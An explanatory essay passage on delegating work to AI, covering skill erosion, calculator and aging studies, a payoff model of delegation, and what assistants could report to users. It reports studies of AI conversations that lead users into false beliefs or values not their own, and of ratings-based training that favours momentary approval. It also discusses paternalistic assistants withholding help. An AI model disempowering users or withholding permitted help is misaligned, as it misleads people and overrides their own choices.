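Melioration is harmful because a person's own rate of use can lower that person's later payoffs, which is possible only in the first four cases. Regret is also a poor guide to whether someone made a mistake. The Ithaca commuters regretted losing a train that none of them could have saved alone, while people who chose the worse pair of gambles saw no reason for regret until someone added up the totals.

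### The case for handing work over

Most people depend on others for food, clothes and medical care without thinking of it as a trap. Suppose an accountant prepares 20 tax returns a week at $80 each and fills the rest of a 40-hour week with advice at $100 an hour. A return takes an hour by hand. An AI system makes more mistakes than the accountant, who needs half an hour to correct each draft.

Without AI, the accountant spends 20 hours on returns and 20 on advice, and earns $3,600. With AI, the returns take 10 hours, which leaves 30 for advice, and the accountant earns $4,600. The accountant should hand over the returns despite being better than the AI at preparing them, because every hour spent on returns is an hour not spent on better-paid advice. Economists call this comparative advantage, the principle that each task should go to whoever gives up less by doing it. After some years the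 accountant will be slower at preparing a return from scratch, which is a normal drawback of specializing.

A further philosophical argument is that the person has lost nothing. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind if it is always at hand, easy to consult and automatically trusted. On this view, a person's abilities include what they can do with such tools. According to New Scientist, Clark considers extending the mind neither good nor bad in itself. He accepts that "offloading begets offloading" can happen, and worries about people who extend their minds into online services that a power cut could make unavailable.

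The notebook example fits AI poorly, because users should not trust AI automatically. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that careful users consult an AI system as they would an adviser, rather than absorbing it into their own thinking. The extended-mind argument therefore applies to skills a person no longer needs, but not to whatever they need to judge the AI's advice.

### Calculators and aging

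School calculators took over a skill that children were still learning. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) drew on two meta-analyses, an older one by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart and a newer one by Aimee Ellington. Together they covered 133 studies, most of them American. On tests without calculators, students who had used them in class scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on calculation in the older analysis, enough to lift an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. In the newer one they scored 0.02 lower, which is practically no difference. When the tests allowed calculators, the gains were 0.64 in the older analysis and 0.32 in the newer one.

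Fourth-graders were an exception. Those who had used calculators scored 0.15 lower when tested without them, and Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, concluded that sustained use at that age appears to damage basic skills. In international tests, countries that let students use calculators freely had lower scores in Year 5 of the English system (ages 9 to 10) but higher scores in Year 9. The international comparison is weak support because countries differ in many other ways, but it fits the idea that children should learn a skill before they delegate it.

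The calculator studies support using a tool while practice continues. They don't show that people can stop practicing arithmetic and stay good at it. Hembree's positive findings apply to calculators used alongside traditional lessons. An English project taught primary school children mental methods and when to use a calculator, and those children later used calculators less often than a comparison group. Researchers know little about how long the skills last. Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, found too few data on retention to draw a conclusion. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* hypothesizes that generative AI may be different because it can write the whole argument, while a calculator only does the sums.

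The evidence on technology use among older people is reassuring at first sight. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) pooled 57 studies of 411,430 adults over 50. People who used computers, smartphones or the internet had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment. If 20% of non-users were impaired, about 9.5% of users would be. Studies that followed people over time found a 26% lower rate of decline among users.

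None of these studies assigned people to use technology, so the association may partly reflect people giving up on smartphones as their memory fails. It held after adjustment for education, income and health, but only 22 of the studies had adjusted for health. Benge and Scullin (2026), in *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?*, a brief for policymakers, write that technology "likely supports cognitive health". Their original paper is more cautious and calls for research on the direction of causation. The results are evidence against the idea that relying on devices wears out the mind in general. They can show little about generative AI, because the studies appeared between 2011 and 2024 and those that followed people did so for about six years on average.

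### The same formula, two answers

In the Harvard game, the average payoff is *B* + (*A* + *C*)*h*, where *h* is the share of recent presses that went to the tempting button, *C* is that button's immediate advantage, and *A* is the effect of its recent use on both buttons' payoffs. Specializing in the tempting button raises the average when *A* + *C* is positive. With *B* = 2/3 and *C* = 1/3, always pressing it is a trap if *A* is −2/3. If *A* is −0.2, it is the best choice and raises the average from 0.67 to 0.80.

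Delegation has an extra complication. The game lowers the payoffs of both buttons equally, whereas lack of practice may do much more harm to unaided work than to work done with AI. Let *u* be the loss on unaided tasks, and *v* the loss on tasks done with AI, for someone who has come to delegate everything. If both losses grow in proportion to *h*, the average becomes

*B* + (*C* − *u*)*h* + (*u* − *v*)*h*².

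When *h* is 1, this is *B* + *C* − *v*, with no loss on unaided work because the person no longer does any. Full delegation is therefore better than none whenever *C* is greater than *v*, however badly unaided skill has decayed.

Suppose *u* is 2/3 and *v* is zero, so losing the skill does not affect work with AI. A person who delegates nothing averages 0.67, and one who delegates everything averages 1. Someone who delegates a quarter of the work averages only 0.625, because they are out of practice at the three-quarters they still do by hand. If *v* is 1/2 instead, full delegation averages 0.5 and is a trap. Whether full delegation is a trap therefore depends on how much of the old skill a person needs to use AI well.

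As AI improves, *C* grows, which favors delegation. The later loss can grow or shrink. A better system needs less direction and makes fewer mistakes to catch, so *v* may shrink toward zero, as it nearly has for calculators. But the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, and people who seldom see mistakes get little practice handling them.

*Managing the Human Fallback* models that second possibility with equations. A worker in the model loses skill when the AI works and the worker leaves the task to it, and gains skill by staying involved. Skill holds steady at the level of involvement where the loss equals the gain. If learning is ten times as strong as forgetting, that level is 50% when the AI fails in one case in ten, and 91% when it fails in one case in a hundred. A firm could reasonably decide that so much involvement is not worthwhile, unless one failure would be a disaster.

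### Does good use depend on the skill it erodes?

The accountant's gain depends on correcting a draft in half an hour, and that speed comes from having prepared hundreds of returns. If correction slows to an hour, the accountant is back at $3,600 a week. Preparing returns by hand again would no longer help, because the accountant has become slower at that too.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, describe an irony of AI at work, in which the expertise people need to supervise the system may weaken. Aviation offers an older example. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Pilots need those skills when the automation stops working.

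*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) suggests that the same thing could happen in offices. It sorted more than 8,000 scenarios of harm from workplace AI agents, and 17% of them described workers who stop questioning or checking what an agent produces. Almost all the scenarios about lost ability involved agents that assist people, which many regard as safer than agents that replace them. The scenarios show what might go wrong, but counting them doesn't measure how often it does.

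Losing a skill that good use does not require is much less serious. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of losing the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining satellite navigation. They do not count this as a loss of power over one's life unless the lost skill is needed to see the world accurately, form one's own values or act on them. Most commuters don't need to navigate unaided for any of these, but an Inuit traveler may, because they must recognize when the straight line on the screen leads somewhere dangerous.

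### Can one go back, and who pays?

A person who could recover a skill in a week has little reason to maintain it. If recovery would take years, keeping the skill has option value, as the train had for Ithaca residents who rarely rode it. The simplest way for an individual to estimate the recovery time is to work unaided for a while and see how long it takes to become good again. An afternoon is too short for this, just as five presses of the patient button are too few to show its benefit.

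*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models a threshold beyond which dependence on AI reinforces itself, and uses observed skill losses to estimate how fast skills decay. By its formula, a skill that fell by 20% in a year would halve in about three years. This assumes that AI caused the whole loss and that the skill would keep declining at the same rate, which nobody has tracked for long enough to confirm. The paper recommends randomized trials that vary people's access to AI and track their skills.

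A trap can be harder to recognize in a group than in one person. Lambiotte found that two populations with the same rate of AI use and the same average skill can end up in opposite states, depending on whether the experts use AI. An organization that tracks only those two measures could therefore fail to tell a reversible habit from an irreversible one. It would also need to know whether the people who still work without AI are skilled enough for others to copy.

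The manager who decides to use AI often doesn't bear the later loss. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models a company that saves on wages by using AI. In every version without apprenticeships, a manager with a short horizon values the saving at more than ten times the measurable later cost. The manager has made no mistake, but the organization bears that cost after the manager has moved on. Wages fall whether or not the company is still training successors, so the wage bill can't show whether skills are being lost. Testing staff without AI would show this, and the company could use the results to estimate how long rebuilding those skills would take.

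This question is easy to answer for a freelancer who decides how much AI to use and keeps the proceeds. It matters most when a manager decides, or when the loss falls on outsiders, such as firms that will one day find no trained beginners to hire.

### Would the person endorse the total?

Even if the accountant can still correct drafts quickly and go back without too much difficulty, they might dislike spending their days checking drafts. The endorsement test covers this, but it is the easiest test to get wrong.

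AI companies routinely collect a much weaker kind of approval, the thumbs-up at the end of a conversation. Sharma and colleagues, a team of four with two members from Anthropic, examined how useful this feedback is. They used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, looking for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that were not their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values.

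A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risks received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Approval fell below average when users had sent messages that the AI wrote for them, often to partners or relatives, and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Conversations in which people had adopted a false belief still received better ratings than average, and most of these people went on believing it. People can notice that a message doesn't sound like them much more easily than they can notice that a belief is false while judging everything by it.

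These ratings are voluntary and cover single conversations, so they can't show how anyone would judge a year of use. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that people may want to defer to someone, which isn't a mistake in itself. Still, the study shows that people's satisfaction at the time is a poor measure of endorsement.

Showing people the whole year would remove some errors but not all. They may misjudge how much time AI saves them, like the participants who expected it to speed up tasks but took just as long. Measured times would correct that. A change in what people want is harder to deal with. Suppose an editor says in January that AI should never write more than half of the magazine, and in December is happy with 90%. The editor may have learned that readers like the result. The editor may also have lost the taste for writing because they no longer do it. It isn't obvious whether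 the January or the December opinion should count.

It would help if the editor had written down in January what would be wrong with 90%. If the worry was losing readers and readership has risen, the editor has evidence for the new opinion. If the worry was losing the habit of writing, being content in December doesn't address it, though the editor may still decide that the habit doesn't matter.

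Researchers could test how much people's approval adapts to their level of delegation by randomly assigning them to different levels for six months, then showing everyone the full range. If people approved of whatever level they had been given, their approval would mostly reflect what they were used to. If people assigned to 90% and people assigned to 30% both preferred something near 50%, their approval would deserve more trust.

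### What an assistant could do about totals

An AI assistant already has some of the records that a person lacks. Once a month, it could show the office worker from the first example what share of the worker's replies it wrote, how many of those were sent without edits, how both figures have changed since January, and when the worker last answered a difficult message alone.

The laboratory games suggest that such a report should show separately how work is going with AI and without it. Players did better when they could see each button's trend, while knowing how much money they were missing made little difference. The assistant can collect figures on unaided work only if the worker still does some tasks without AI.

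Practice can be cheap. Preparing one return in 20 by hand takes the accountant an extra half hour a week, which could have gone to $50 of advice. The practice pays for itself if, without it, correcting each of the other 19 drafts would take more than about a minute and a half longer. Nobody knows whether one return a week would be enough. An assistant can also leave part of each task to the user. Kewenig and colleagues' writing assistant asked people to set goals and break the task into steps, which the researchers see as the counterpart of handing over the rest. Users rated that assistant lower than the ordinary version, even though it did them more good.

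A company that trained its assistant on such ratings might well remove the extra step. Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, call this problem alignment myopia, which means focusing on what users prefer now and paying too little attention to later consequences. They pair near-term benefits with long-term risks, such as less mental effort with weaker critical thinking, and companionship with social withdrawal. They want developers to train models on signals that cover weeks and years as well as single replies. The paper draws on other people's studies and does not test this kind of training.

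Some evidence goes against the simplest version of their argument. Sharma and colleagues took a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people prefer, and used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts. The prompts were designed to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgment. Picking answers this way neither reduced the share that took over the user's judgment nor raised it substantially. Standard training may therefore leave the problem uncorrected but not make it much worse.

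Long-term measures can also go wrong. Denton and colleagues point out that companies whose recommendation systems choose what people see on video and social media sites moved from counting clicks to measuring "long-term value". In practice they mostly measured whether users kept coming back, which people also do when they have a habit they would like to break. Judging an assistant by next year's subscriptions would do little to reward it for telling users that they have become too dependent on it.

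The charge of paternalism is that a competent adult who asks for a finished draft should get one, without a lesson in self-reliance. Someone with a report due in an hour doesn't need an assistant to decide that they should practice. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that what users prefer may conflict with what is good for them and that people and cultures disagree about what a good life is, and they say developers should not impose a single idea of it. Sharma and colleagues go further and call an assistant disempowering if it replaces the user's values with its own, even if this is meant to help.

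The charge is strongest against an assistant that withholds help. Giving users a monthly figure or offering them practice leaves the decision with them, although whoever chooses the figures still has some influence. An assistant may also hold back if the user has asked it to, for example by setting a rule that the worker will write one reply in five without help. If the worker overrides the rule on a busy afternoon, the assistant should comply and include the exception in the next report. Schools are different, because teachers decide every day that students should do work they would rather avoid.

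People could easily come to dismiss these reports unread, as they do approval prompts. A sensible assistant would therefore ask the user once whether the total is acceptable, remember the answer, and raise the subject again only if the total rises well above what the user approved or the quality of the user's unaided work falls. Each assistant would still see only its own share of the total, so a worker who uses one for email, another for spreadsheets and a third for code would have to add up three reports.
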